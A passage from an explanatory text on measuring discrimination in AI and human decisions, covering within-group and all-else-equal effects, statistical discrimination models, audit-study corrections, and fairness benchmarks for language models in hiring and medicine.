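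A positive result means that the bank's criteria pass on a disadvantage that the causal model attributes to sex. It does not show that the software reacts to sex, or that a bank is forbidden to consider salary. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the test for indirect discrimination in EU law, where an apparently neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. The result is also only as reliable as the causal model, which experts have to agree on. The model must include every factor that affects several of its variables, which is difficult to check.

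Leavitt's own answer is that there are several effects of race, and that researchers should choose among them openly. The all-else-equal effect compares Black and white people with the same other features. The within-race effect compares them with the features that are typical of each group:

all-else-equal effect = average of [score(Black, v) − score(white, v)] over one shared mix of features v

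within-race effect = average of score(Black, v) over Black people's features − average of score(white, v) over white people's features.

Both are causal effects on the same decision-maker, and the same randomised experiment can estimate both. Leavitt demonstrates this with an experiment by Zárate and co-authors, in which Hispanic Americans rated a fictional politician after hearing a speech. The politician was either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. In the versions that Leavitt uses for this comparison, part of the speech was in Spanish, with an American or a native accent. The last column gives the share of real candidates for the U.S. House with a native accent, among those who ran advertisements in Spanish:

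| Candidate | Rating with American accent | Rating with native accent | Real candidates with native accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.63 | 4% |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 83% |

With the accent held constant, the candidate's ethnicity made almost no difference, and the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). If each candidate instead speaks as real candidates of his group do, the averages are

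Hispanic: (0.17 × 0.49) + (0.83 × 0.62) ≈ 0.60

white: (0.96 × 0.49) + (0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.50.

The within-race effect is therefore 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). All of it comes from the accent, which listeners liked equally in both candidates. Someone who considers language separate from ethnicity would call this a preference for native-sounding Spanish. Leavitt argues that the data cannot settle whether that view is right.

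An ordinary paired audit estimates the effect of changing the marker with all else equal, except for whatever else the marker conveys. Measuring the within-race effect for an AI system takes no special experiment, because the same system judges every input. If the features used are those of the system's real applicants, the within-race effect is the difference in average scores between the groups. That difference includes any gap in qualifications, which most people would not want to count as discrimination.

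Leavitt also allows for mixed effects, which hold some features constant and let others vary with race. Health care researchers have used a mixed effect to compare patients with the same medical needs while letting income differ between the groups as it does in reality. In the résumé software, the all-else-equal effect of a Black name is 0.1 points. An auditor who holds qualifications constant but lets the choice of college vary would report the full difference of 0.2 points.

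## When the marker predicts quality

A system that screens job applicants cannot observe their quality directly, so it has to estimate it from imperfect evidence such as a résumé or an interview. If one group's applicants are better on average, for whatever reason, a name that signals the group carries some information about the applicant's quality, and a system built to be accurate will use it. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of car insurers that charge men more because accident rates differ by sex. Statistical discrimination is usually contrasted with taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group.

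Both kinds produce a gap in a paired audit, even if the name signals nothing about class or birthplace. But a system that infers quality accurately from group membership makes no systematic errors against either group, so it can fail a paired audit but pass a stratified accuracy audit.

### The best estimate from a noisy application

Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, proposed the basic model, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, worked out much of what it implies. An employer wants to know an applicant's quality but sees only a signal of it, such as a test score:

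signal = quality + noise.

Within a group, quality varies around a mean m with variance t. The noise averages zero, has variance s and is unrelated to quality. The employer combines the signal with the group mean:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × m.

To find the best weight w, write out the error:

quality − estimate = (1 − w)(quality − m) − w × noise.

Because quality and noise are unrelated, the average squared error is

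(1 − w)² t + w² s.

A larger w reduces the first term, which comes from people who differ from their group's average, and increases the second, which comes from noise. The sum is smallest where (1 − w)t = ws, which gives

w = t / (t + s).

If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, no other rule has a smaller average squared error. When the signal is precise, w is close to 1 and the group mean hardly matters. As the signal gets noisier, w falls toward 0, until everyone in the group gets nearly the same estimate.

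### When group averages differ

Suppose t is 80 and s is 20, so w is 0.8. Applicants in group A have an average quality of 65 and those in group B an average of 60. An application with a signal of 70 then gets (0.8 × 70) + (0.2 × 65) = 69 with an A marker and (0.8 × 70) + (0.2 × 60) = 68 with a B marker. The same happens at every other signal:

paired gap = (1 − w) × difference in means = 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

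An auditor who swaps names on these applications would report a one-point penalty against B, but comparing the scores with true quality would show a mean signed error of zero and a mean squared error of 16 in both groups.

The developer could remove the gap by using the midpoint of the two means, 62.5, for everyone. The name would then make no difference, but B's applicants would get an average score of (0.8 × 60) + (0.2 × 62.5) = 60.5, half a point more than they deserve, and A's would get half a point less than they deserve.

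| System | Paired gap | Mean signed error (A / B) | Average squared error (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each group's own mean | 1 | 0 / 0 | 16 / 16 |
| Uses the midpoint for everyone | 0 | −0.5 / +0.5 | 16.25 / 16.25 |

The squared error rises by 0.5², or 0.25, in both groups, so an auditor who compares only the size of the errors would find no difference between the groups for either system. The auditor could detect the change from signed errors, but with a spread of about four points around each estimate, an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 250 people per group and perfect labels. A developer who trained a group-blind system to be as accurate as possible would get one close to the midpoint system. Its weight on the signal would be slightly higher, about 0.81, and its signed errors would be about 0.47 instead of 0.5.

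The same conflict can arise between two stratified audits that match people differently. Among applicants whose true quality is 65, the accurate system gives members of A an average score of 65 and members of B an average of 64, while the midpoint system gives both groups 64.5. An auditor who compares people with the same quality label, as Gayed did with essays in the same score band, will therefore find a one-point penalty in the accurate system and none in the midpoint system. If the auditor instead compares people who received the same score from the system, the accurate system is perfectly calibrated and the midpoint system underrates A by one point relative to B. Aigner and Cain noticed this in their own model, where each group's average pay matched its average productivity, but at every level of ability workers from the lower-scoring group earned less.

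According to the formula, the gap is zero and the conflict vanishes if the group means are equal or the signal contains no noise, as long as the signal is equally reliable for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues give a more general condition, that group membership adds no information about the correct answer once the system has the rest of the input. The best predictor that ignores group is then as good as the best one that uses it. Where the condition fails, they expect a system given the group to predict better. The relevant groups are the people who actually apply, who can differ from the wider population. If only the strongest members of B apply, their average might equal A's even though the population averages differ.

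A paired gap of zero doesn't prove that a developer has given up this accuracy, either. The system can ignore the name and still use the group mean if it can infer the group from the rest of the application, as a simple statistical model did with the blinded Texas teaching applications.

### When one group's applications are harder to read

Even when two groups have the same average quality, the marker can still matter if the application is a noisier signal of quality in one group than in the other. Suppose quality has a mean of 60 and a variance of 80 in both groups, but the noise variance is 20 for A and 80 for B. The best weight on the signal is then 80/100, or 0.8, for A and 80/160, or 0.5, for B.

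| Signal | Score with A marker | Score with B marker |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 76 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 44 | 50 |

The system gives less weight to the signal in B's applications and moves their scores towards the average. Strong applicants in B therefore score six points lower than they would with an A marker, and weak ones score six points higher. In general, the A score exceeds the B score by 0.3 × (signal − 60). Three auditors who tested the system with strong, average and weak applications respectively would find a penalty for B, no gap and a penalty for A, and all three would have measured correctly.

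The stratified audit is more useful here than it was with unequal means. Signed errors still average zero in both groups, but the average squared error is 16 for A and 40 for B, a clear performance disparity. Treating the groups alike would not remove it. With a weight of 0.8 for everyone, the paired gap would be zero at every signal, but B's average squared error would rise from 40 to about 54.

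Phelps mostly assumed the reverse, that test scores predicted ability better for Black workers. Aigner and Cain found this implausible. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted college grades less well for Black students, and that Black workers' earnings fell further behind white workers' as schooling and experience increased. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's later résumé experiment, a better résumé also helped white-named applicants much more than Black-named ones. Unequal reliability would explain that, but so would employers paying less attention to a Black applicant's strengths.

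If an employer hires only top scorers, the losses and gains no longer balance. In both groups, 13.2% of applicants have a true quality of 70 or more. But if the employer hires everyone who scores at least 70, 10.6% of A's applicants reach the cutoff and only 5.7% of B's do, an impact ratio of 0.54. With a cutoff of 50, 94% of B's applicants would pass, compared with 89% of A's. The eleven models in the Texas study also had impact ratios that changed with the hiring threshold, although that study cannot show whether unequal reliability was the reason.

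Aigner and Cain describe the result of hiring from the top as discrimination in market outcomes, even though the employer treats everyone according to expected quality. They also consider employers who dislike uncertainty and mark down any applicant who is hard to assess, which would lower B's average pay even without a hiring bar. They doubt this could explain much of the real wage gap, which they put at perhaps 10% to 30% for workers with the same schooling. Large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, and employers who mind the risk less would bid for the underpriced workers.

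### The critique by Heckman and Siegelman

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that unequal variances undermine paired audits of employers in general. Heckman (1998) concludes in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. The critique applies even if the two applications match perfectly and employers believe both groups are equally good on average.

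Suppose an employer calls an applicant back when the visible quality on the résumé plus some hidden quality exceeds a bar. The employer applies the same bar to everyone and has no preference between groups. But hidden quality varies more among white applicants, with a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 1 among Black applicants. A résumé that falls one unit short of the bar needs hidden strengths to make up for it, and more of the white applicants have them:

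| Visible quality relative to the bar | White callback rate | Black callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below | 25% | 16% |
| At the bar | 50% | 50% |
| One unit above | 75% | 84% |

An auditor who sent weak résumés would conclude that the employer discriminates against Black applicants, and one who sent strong résumés would conclude the opposite. If the Black applicants had the greater spread, both results would reverse. Auditors usually cannot tell whether their invented résumés are weak or strong by a particular employer's standards, so they cannot tell which way their results are distorted.

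Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, found a way to correct for this, provided that the auditor varies the quality of the résumés. Let x be visible quality, β its value to the employer, c the bar, γ a penalty for Black applicants, and σ the standard deviation of hidden quality in each group. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

white callback rate = Φ((βx − c) / σ_white)

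Black callback rate = Φ((βx + γ − c) / σ_Black).

With résumés of only one quality, the auditor has two callback rates and cannot tell whether they differ because of γ or because σ_white and σ_Black differ. With résumés of several qualities, the auditor can measure how steeply callbacks rise with x in each group. Inside Φ, these slopes are β/σ_white and β/σ_Black. Dividing one by the other gives the ratio of the two standard deviations, which lets the auditor work out γ.

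The method assumes that β is the same for both groups, meaning that an extra year of experience adds as much to a Black applicant's perceived productivity as to a white applicant's. An employer who discounted only Black applicants' degrees would violate this assumption. The auditor can partly check it by varying several features. If only hidden variance differs, the ratio of the Black slope to the white slope should be the same for experience, honours, special skills and every other feature varied. The correction also assumes that hidden quality follows a normal distribution and that employers use a fixed hiring threshold.

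Neumark applied the method to 4,784 of the résumés from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. Hidden quality seemed to vary more among Black applicants, by a factor of 1.37 with controls for résumé features and 1.26 with neighbourhood controls added. A greater spread raises the callback rate for weak résumés, so it would have partly hidden discrimination. An ordinary analysis gives a racial gap in callbacks of about 3 percentage points. In the corrected analysis, discrimination itself lowered the callback rate for Black applicants by 8.6 points (7.0 with neighbourhood controls), and the greater spread raised it by 6.2 (4.5). These corrected figures are slopes at the average résumé and can't be read as literal changes, because the average callback rate was only 8%.

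The correction therefore strengthened the evidence of discrimination, but by an uncertain amount. The 95% interval around the 8.6 points runs from about 1 to 16, and neither ratio of standard deviations was significantly different from 1. In Neumark's simulations, the method gave the right answer when its assumptions held. When he broke an assumption by giving visible quality a different value in each group, the method overestimated or underestimated real discrimination but did not falsely indicate any where there was none. He tested only one specific case of this violation.

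Neumark regards the effect of unequal variance as largely an artefact of the experiment, because auditors send applications from a narrow range of quality while real applicants span a wide one. That is a good reason to separate the effect from γ, but a weaker reason to ignore it in an AI system. If the system discounts everything in B's applications, strong applicants in B lose out whenever they apply, and at an employer that hires only strong applicants the effect will mostly disadvantage B.

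### Scores instead of yes or no

Much of this difficulty comes from having only a callback or a rejection as the outcome. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes, such as the prices car dealers quote different customers. An AI system often produces a score, and an auditor who can read it doesn't need to infer hidden variances from callback rates. The auditor can score applications of several known qualities under both markers and plot score against quality. If the two lines are parallel, the marker shifts every score by the same amount, as unequal group means would. If they cross or spread apart, the system gives the same evidence different weight depending on the group. The auditor can then report the gap at each level of quality instead of a single average.

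A coarse score brings back part of the problem. If a model rates applicants from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, a shift of 0.2 changes the rating only for those near a boundary, so the measured gap again depends on which applications the auditor chose. With some models, the auditor can see the probability of a "yes" as well as the final answer. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) measures responses in logits, the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other. Race and gender information changed the response by an average of 1.34 logits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 3.85 in GPT-4.1. Shifts of these sizes would raise a probability of 50% to about 79% and 98% respectively, or lower it to about 21% and 2%.

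Those averages ignore direction, so they resemble a flip rate more than a paired gap. To look for a consistent direction, the researchers predicted each response from the model's response to the same scenario without race and gender, then added race and gender as predictors. The fit improved significantly for both models, which means that they systematically favoured some groups. But this kind of analysis estimates one shift per group, as if the lines were parallel. To detect unequal weighting, an auditor would also have to let the slope differ by group.

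*Monocultural Biases* (2026), a hiring audit of ten language models, has the variation in résumé quality that Neumark's method requires. Its published regressions include three measures of quality alongside race, sex and age, and give one coefficient per measure for all candidates. The next step would be to estimate the quality coefficients separately for Black and white candidates, though this would reveal little about some models. For the untuned version of Granite 4, the coefficient for Black candidates was −0.06 and none of the quality coefficients was significant. If a model barely responds to quality, its quality coefficients contain almost no information about how it weighs evidence, and there is little basis for describing its racial gap as an inference about quality.

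### Adding information

Parallel lines still don't show why the scores differ. The system may estimate that the group means are 5 points apart, or it may deduct a point for the marker regardless of its estimates. An auditor can often distinguish these explanations by giving the system more evidence of quality.

Suppose each application contains n independent pieces of evidence, each as noisy as the single signal before. Averaging them divides the noise variance by n, so the best weight becomes

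w = t / (t + s/n).

When t is 80, s is 20 and the group means are 5 points apart, the gap due to inference shrinks quickly, while a fixed penalty stays the same.

| Pieces of evidence | Weight on the evidence | Gap from inference | Gap from a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

If a system did both, the gap would level off at the size of the fixed penalty. A gap caused by unequal reliability also shrinks with more evidence. In the example where a signal of 80 produced a gap of six points, four such signals would reduce it to 2.8.

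The new evidence has to be of the same kind as the old. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that the method works with more of the same, such as additional customer reviews, but not with a mixture such as test scores plus education history, because an evaluator might interpret the second kind differently for each group. With an LLM, a longer application may also make the model attend less to the name, whatever the extra text says. The auditor could check this by padding other copies with irrelevant text of the same length. If the gap shrinks just as much in those copies, the extra evidence was not the reason.

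*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this test. It compares how LLMs judged students from different backgrounds when the description was vague and when it contained concrete metrics. With concrete metrics, the mean absolute bias fell from 0.19 to 0.07 overall, from 0.31 to 0.08 for socioeconomic groups, and from 0.15 to 0.06 for racial groups. The decline is consistent with the researchers' suggestion that LLMs fill gaps in the information with associations about the group.

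On one question, the gap between groups reversed with the type of description. With vague but positive descriptions, the models' responses attributed a lack of effort to immigrant and working-class students more than to the comparison student, by 0.25 and 0.23. With neutral metrics, the responses were more favorable to the same two groups, by 0.30 and 0.29. If the first gap came from a belief about group averages, more evidence should have shrunk it, not reversed it. The responses may reflect an assumption that the same grades take more effort from a student with fewer advantages. The descriptions differed in how good the student looked as well as in precision, so the reversal can't be attributed to precision alone. Auditors can isolate the effect of added evidence by keeping the student's apparent quality constant.

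### Mistaken beliefs about groups

A gap that shrinks with more information suggests a belief about the group, but that belief may be false. Suppose both groups average 62.5, but the system acts as if A averaged 65 and B averaged 60. The paired gap is one point and shrinks as evidence accumulates, just as it did for the accurate system, so the paired audit cannot distinguish the two systems. A stratified audit with sound labels can, because this system overrates A's applicants by half a point on average and underrates B's by the same amount.

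Bohren and colleagues argue that economists have largely overlooked this possibility. They reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination published in ten leading economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Nearly half tested whether preferences or beliefs were the cause, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were true.

Different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same decisions. Suppose an employer hires anyone with an estimated quality of 70 or more. If w is 0.8 and the group mean is 60, an applicant needs a signal of 72.5. An employer who wrongly thinks the group mean is 56 will require a signal of 73.5. An employer who knows the mean is 60 but dislikes the group, and requires an estimated quality of 70.8 from its members, will also require a signal of 73.5. An experiment that records only whom these last two employers hire at each signal cannot distinguish between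 them.

Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a hiring experiment. Some participants, acting as workers, answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, saw 20 worker profiles with details such as country, gender, age and favourite drink, and stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, and less to women than to men. Americans and Indians had actually done equally well on the questions. Women had done worse than men, and the gap in performance was larger than the gap in wage offers.

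A researcher who assumed accurate beliefs would have concluded that the employers disliked Americans and men. But the employers had also reported believing that Americans had done much worse than Indians and that women had done only slightly worse than men. These mistaken beliefs explained most of the gap in offers between Americans and Indians and a large part of the gender gap. When the researchers told the employers the true group averages and showed them ten more workers, the offers moved in the direction correct beliefs would imply. Employers who had stated these beliefs only to cover for dislike would have had little reason to change their offers.

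Aigner and Cain dismissed the idea that mistaken beliefs could cause lasting discrimination, because competitors would profit by hiring the workers whom mistaken employers undervalued. Bohren and colleagues reply that employers often get little feedback. An employer that rarely hires from a group has few chances to learn that its opinion of the group is wrong.

More information about individual workers weakens employers' mistaken beliefs about groups, even if no one corrects those beliefs directly. In *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025) split the effect of this information on a group's average pay into two parts. The first never lowers pay, because employers who know their workers better can match them to more suitable tasks. The second comes from correcting misperceptions, which raises the pay of a group that employers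 had underrated and lowers the pay of one they had overrated. Both parts affect whether a pay gap between equally skilled groups narrows, and the researchers identify conditions under which it does.

Auditors should be careful about assuming which beliefs an LLM has. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that human employers give equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than white ones, while language models favour the Black candidates by 9%. For disabled candidates, the penalty is 41% among human employers and 6% among the models. Women have a 4% advantage with human employers and 13% with the models. A model that had absorbed employers' beliefs from its training text should also favour white candidates. It seems more likely that developers added the reversal later, perhaps as a fixed adjustment, but the comparison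 doesn't test that. Repeating it with more evidence of quality in the same applications would help to settle the question.

### Is accurate inference from group membership wrong?

Even when an auditor has established that a system's one-point gap comes from an accurate estimate of group averages, people disagree about whether the system is treating anyone unfairly.

Aigner and Cain define economic discrimination between groups as average pay out of proportion to average productivity, and by that definition the accurate system does not discriminate. An employer who paid A and B the same for the same test score would underpay A, whose members are more productive at that score. Aigner and Cain also reject the complaint that the employer judges people by their group instead of as individuals. Any test score puts a person into a group of everyone with that score, and an employer without perfect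 knowledge has to rely on some average.

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further and argue that ignoring group membership can itself be unfair. Among people with similar criminal records, women usually go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men. A risk score that ignores gender therefore overstates the danger women pose, and judges who rely on it may treat them too harshly. For this reason, some places, including Wisconsin, use separate risk assessment tools for men and women. A paired audit of these tools would show a gap in every pair where gender changed the score, and removing that gap would harm women. Corbett-Davies and Goel would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using gender or race if necessary, and then treat people with equal risk alike.

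Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius, whom Aigner and Cain quote, take the opposing view. They consider it discrimination to treat each member of a group as if they had its average characteristics, even when the employer is right about the average. In the first example, an applicant in B with a quality of 65 can expect a score of 64, and an equally good applicant in A can expect 65. The applicant in B loses a point because of other people's qualities, even though B's scores are right on average. Aigner and Cain's reply about test scores is correct but incomplete, because a test score, unlike group membership, reflects something the applicant did.

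Aigner and Cain accept that the difference in averages may come from discrimination in schooling, which they would call discrimination before the labour market, not in it. An employer who draws accurate inferences from the difference still passes the disadvantage on. Such inferences can also help to sustain the difference. If employers give members of B less credit for the same evidence of skill, as in the second example, those people have less reason to invest in skills, and Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz showed in 1983 how lower investment could then persist. An audit at one moment would show that the system's estimates were accurate, but could not detect that decisions based on them had contributed to the difference.

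These arguments apply more strongly to some cases than to others. The risk tool uses gender to correct an error that would otherwise harm women, while the hypothetical hiring system uses group membership to lower the scores of a group that is already behind. Someone can consistently accept the first and reject the second, but accuracy can't be the reason, because both systems are accurate.

American law is closer to the opposing view. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race or gender as suspect from the start, though they allow some that serve a compelling interest. For employment, Neumark cites EEOC guidance that employers may not assume that races or sexes differ in qualities an application or interview does not show. He therefore counts gaps caused by assumed group averages, as well as gaps caused by dislike, as discrimination in the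 legal sense. On that reading, an employer whose screening software lowered scores for Black names could not defend it by proving that the software's errors averaged zero in both groups.

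## When the correct answer depends on the group

In statistical discrimination, a system uses a group marker, such as a name, to estimate something else, such as an applicant's quality. Two applicants of the same quality deserve the same score, and with enough other evidence the system would not need the marker. For other questions, the correct answer depends on the group, no matter how much other information the system has.

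For example, almost all men aged 18 to 25 in the United States must register for a possible military draft, and women do not have to, according to VI Consortium's *Automatic Selective Service Registration to Begin in December 2026*. If an auditor asks a system whether a 19-year-old American man must register, and then asks the same about a woman, the correct answers are yes and then no. A paired audit that counts every changed answer as bias would fail a system that answered correctly and pass one that answered yes both times, although the second system misinforms women.

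Medicine has many such cases. If a 25-year-old woman has sudden lower abdominal pain, a doctor should usually order a pregnancy test, because the cause could be a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill her. For a man with the same pain, the test is pointless, and the doctor should consider a twisted testicle instead. Sex can also change which treatment is safe. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so a woman who could become pregnant needs pregnancy tests and contraception while taking it. Sometimes sex only changes the odds of a disease that both men and women get. It is then a clue, like the name on a job application, and a good enough test result can make it redundant.

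Suppose an auditor has 200 pairs of questions about men and women. In 100 pairs the correct answers differ, and in the other 100 they are the same. All three systems below answer correctly for men:

| System | Flip rate | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question correctly | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gives women the same answers as men | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Changes its answer for women only where it should not | 50% | 100% | 0% |

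The flip rate makes the second system look best and cannot distinguish the first from the third.

### Measuring difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating groups identically. They use the term "difference awareness" for a model's ability to treat groups differently where it should.

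Wang and colleagues use two types of questions. Descriptive questions are about facts, such as whether the law requires women to register for the draft. Normative questions are about values, such as whether the law should require this. American lawmakers are split on that question, according to ABC News (2026). Wang and colleagues also describe correlation benchmarks, such as asking a model to complete "The woman worked as", which don't specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They built none of these, because without that information nobody can say whether a difference between groups is correct.

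| Type | Subject | What a typical question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Religion | Which of two countries had a larger share of Christians |
| Descriptive | Occupation | Which group an occupation overrepresents |
| Descriptive | Law | Whether a synagogue may hire only Jewish candidates as its director |
| Descriptive | Asylum | Which religious group has the better claim to asylum |
| Normative | Assumptions | Which of two assumptions about people is more harmful |
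| Normative | Phrases | Which of two phrases about groups is more harmful |
| Normative | Affirmative action | Which group needs more help to enter an occupation |
| Normative | Cultural appropriation | Who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party |

Each of the eight benchmarks has 2,000 questions, for a total of 16,000. The correct answer is one of two groups in half the questions, and that there is no relevant difference in the other half. The questions test whether a model can identify when a difference between groups matters. This is not a paired audit, because each question names both groups. The questions are less varied than their number suggests. The 1,000 legal questions in each half come from 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times.

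Wang and colleagues use two measures. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks a group, and let X be the number on which it picks a group although there is no relevant difference. Then

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + X).

Random guessing scores about one-third on both difference awareness and contextual awareness. A model that always answers "no difference" gets half of all questions right but has a difference awareness of 0. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, has a difference awareness of 1 but a contextual awareness of 0.5.

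The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. Models with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness.

When Wang and colleagues added four published debiasing prompts to the questions for three of the larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case; the exception was the asylum benchmark. For instance, after a model had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, a prompt telling it to be fair would change its answer to neither sex. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

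The harm is clearest on the descriptive questions, where the models' answers changed from correct to incorrect. The declines were larger on the normative questions, but someone who opposes affirmative action might not regard the new answers as errors. Wang and colleagues accept that users may disagree with their normative labels, and advise against averaging scores across the benchmarks. One debiasing prompt also included the claim that the law forbids considering any protected characteristic, so a model that answered "no difference" was partly following instructions.

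### A rule of equal treatment

Models may be able to recognise relevant differences even when they score low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models substitute a simpler rule, treating everyone alike, because the question makes them recognise whether the groups differ in a relevant way and decide what follows from it at the same time.

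Zhang and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. Their prompt first describes two principles from the philosopher John Rawls: equal basic liberties for everyone, and inequalities only where they most benefit the worst off. The model picks the principle that applies, answering "liberty" or "difference", and then answers the original question. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative benchmarks. They left out the descriptive benchmarks because a wrong answer there might only show that the model lacked a fact.

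The two-stage prompt produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, against four other methods. One of those methods gave the model two solved examples from the same benchmark. Averaging the published results over the ten models gives a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Difference awareness, direct question | Difference awareness, two stages | All questions correct, direct question | All questions correct, two stages |
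|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 52% | 29% | 40% |
| Phrases | 24% | 53% | 60% | 72% |
| Affirmative action | 57% | 85% | 55% | 55% |
| Cultural appropriation | 43% | 54% | 65% | 64% |

The models answered better on the first two benchmarks. On the other two, they recognised more real differences but also reported more differences that did not exist, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. On affirmative action, five of the ten models answered "difference" to every question in the first stage, although that was right for only half of the questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may still be using the shortcut, but in the first stage.

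They also replaced the models' first-stage answers with correct or incorrect ones. On affirmative action, correct answers raised overall accuracy to 77%, though "liberty" nearly reveals that neither group needs extra help. On the assumptions benchmark, accuracy was 41% with correct first-stage answers and 39% with incorrect ones, so the two-stage prompt must have helped there for some reason other than models accurately recognizing relevant differences.

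The researchers also examined the internal activity of seven open models as they answered the questions directly. In six of them, over 70% of scenarios activated neurons associated with equal treatment more than neurons associated with difference. This supports the idea that equal treatment is a default, but it doesn't show that the models could have judged each case correctly without that default.

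### A label for each version

An auditor can keep the paired design and still allow for correct differences. Before running the system, experts write down the correct answer to each version of a pair separately. The auditor then counts correct answers instead of changed ones:

accuracy gap = (pairs with only the first version correct − pairs with only the second correct) / all pairs.

McNemar's test works as before, with these two counts as b and c. For numerical outputs, the auditor subtracts the difference that should be there:

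difference in signed errors = paired gap − difference in labels.

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg for a man and 5 mg for a woman, and a system recommends 10 mg and 7 mg. The woman gets 2 mg too much, so the paired gap is 3 mg when it should be 5 mg. A developer who tried to reduce the gap to zero could make her overdose worse.

*FairMedQA* (2025) compares accuracy within 4,806 pairs of medical questions based on 801 patient descriptions. Across twelve models, the accuracy gaps between groups ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. In an early version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 answered only the white patient's version correctly in 16.2% of the race pairs. Its accuracy gap was 14.9 points, so it must have answered only the Black patient's version correctly in about 1.3%. A flip rate would have added these two kinds of error together.

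Those gaps do not measure how often real patients would get worse answers, because in the early version an LLM rewrote each question up to three times, using feedback on failed attempts, to make another model answer wrongly. The rewriting also changed more than the group. In one pair about a cancer drug, the white patient went to a leading cancer centre, while the Black patient went to a community clinic and could not get certain standard treatments because of his insurance. The question was how the drug that damaged his hearing works, so his access to treatments is relevant to the answer. The benchmark keeps the original answer for both versions, so it illustrates how to compare accuracy within pairs but not how to handle answers that should differ.

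Counting changed answers would be even less informative. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of the answers from six models. Some changes may have corrected an error or replaced one wrong answer with another. The researchers caution that a change is not automatically evidence of unfairness.

### Cases in which the group should not matter

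Another approach is to use only cases in which both versions have the same correct answer. Young and Matthews did this in their pain-management audit, since the same injury calls for the same pain relief whatever the patient's race.

For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases from 44 medical specialties in which sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses, ten times with the patient as a man and ten times as a woman, and combined each set of ten lists into one. In 58% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, the man's list contained at least one diagnosis that the woman's did not. But the researchers did not measure how much two combined lists for the same patient would differ. For ChatGPT, the overlap between the men's and women's lists fell from 0.76 to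 0.50 as they raised the temperature, which suggests that randomness caused part of the difference. A difference in only the fifth diagnosis may also have no effect on the patient's care.

Even a perfect result on such cases would show nothing about how a system handles cases where sex matters. Removing the patient's sex from the input does not solve the problem either, because the system then lacks information it needs and may guess. When Tsintsiper and colleagues left sex out and made the models choose one, all four labeled every psychiatry patient female and every urology patient male. The models mostly declined to guess when the prompt allowed it.

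Auditors should not rely on an LLM to decide which cases belong in which set. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asked models whether a patient's gender was relevant to a case and whether it was necessary. Llama 3.1 8B labeled gender relevant in none of the neurology cases when the prompt gave the model a female persona, in 33% with a male persona and in 50% with neither. In some specialties, models labeled gender necessary more often than relevant, even though anything necessary must also be relevant.

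### Disputed labels

Human experts also disagree about when the answers should differ. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, had physicians and health equity specialists assess answers to pairs of questions from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. The raters judged whether the ideal answers differed, whether the model's answers differed, and whether the model's answers showed bias. The equity specialists were more likely than the physicians to say that the ideal answers differed.

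When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers differed, reported bias had no clear relationship with how similar the model's answers were. This is understandable because a model can err here either by ignoring the difference or by making the wrong distinction. The researchers concluded that their method needed more work for these pairs.

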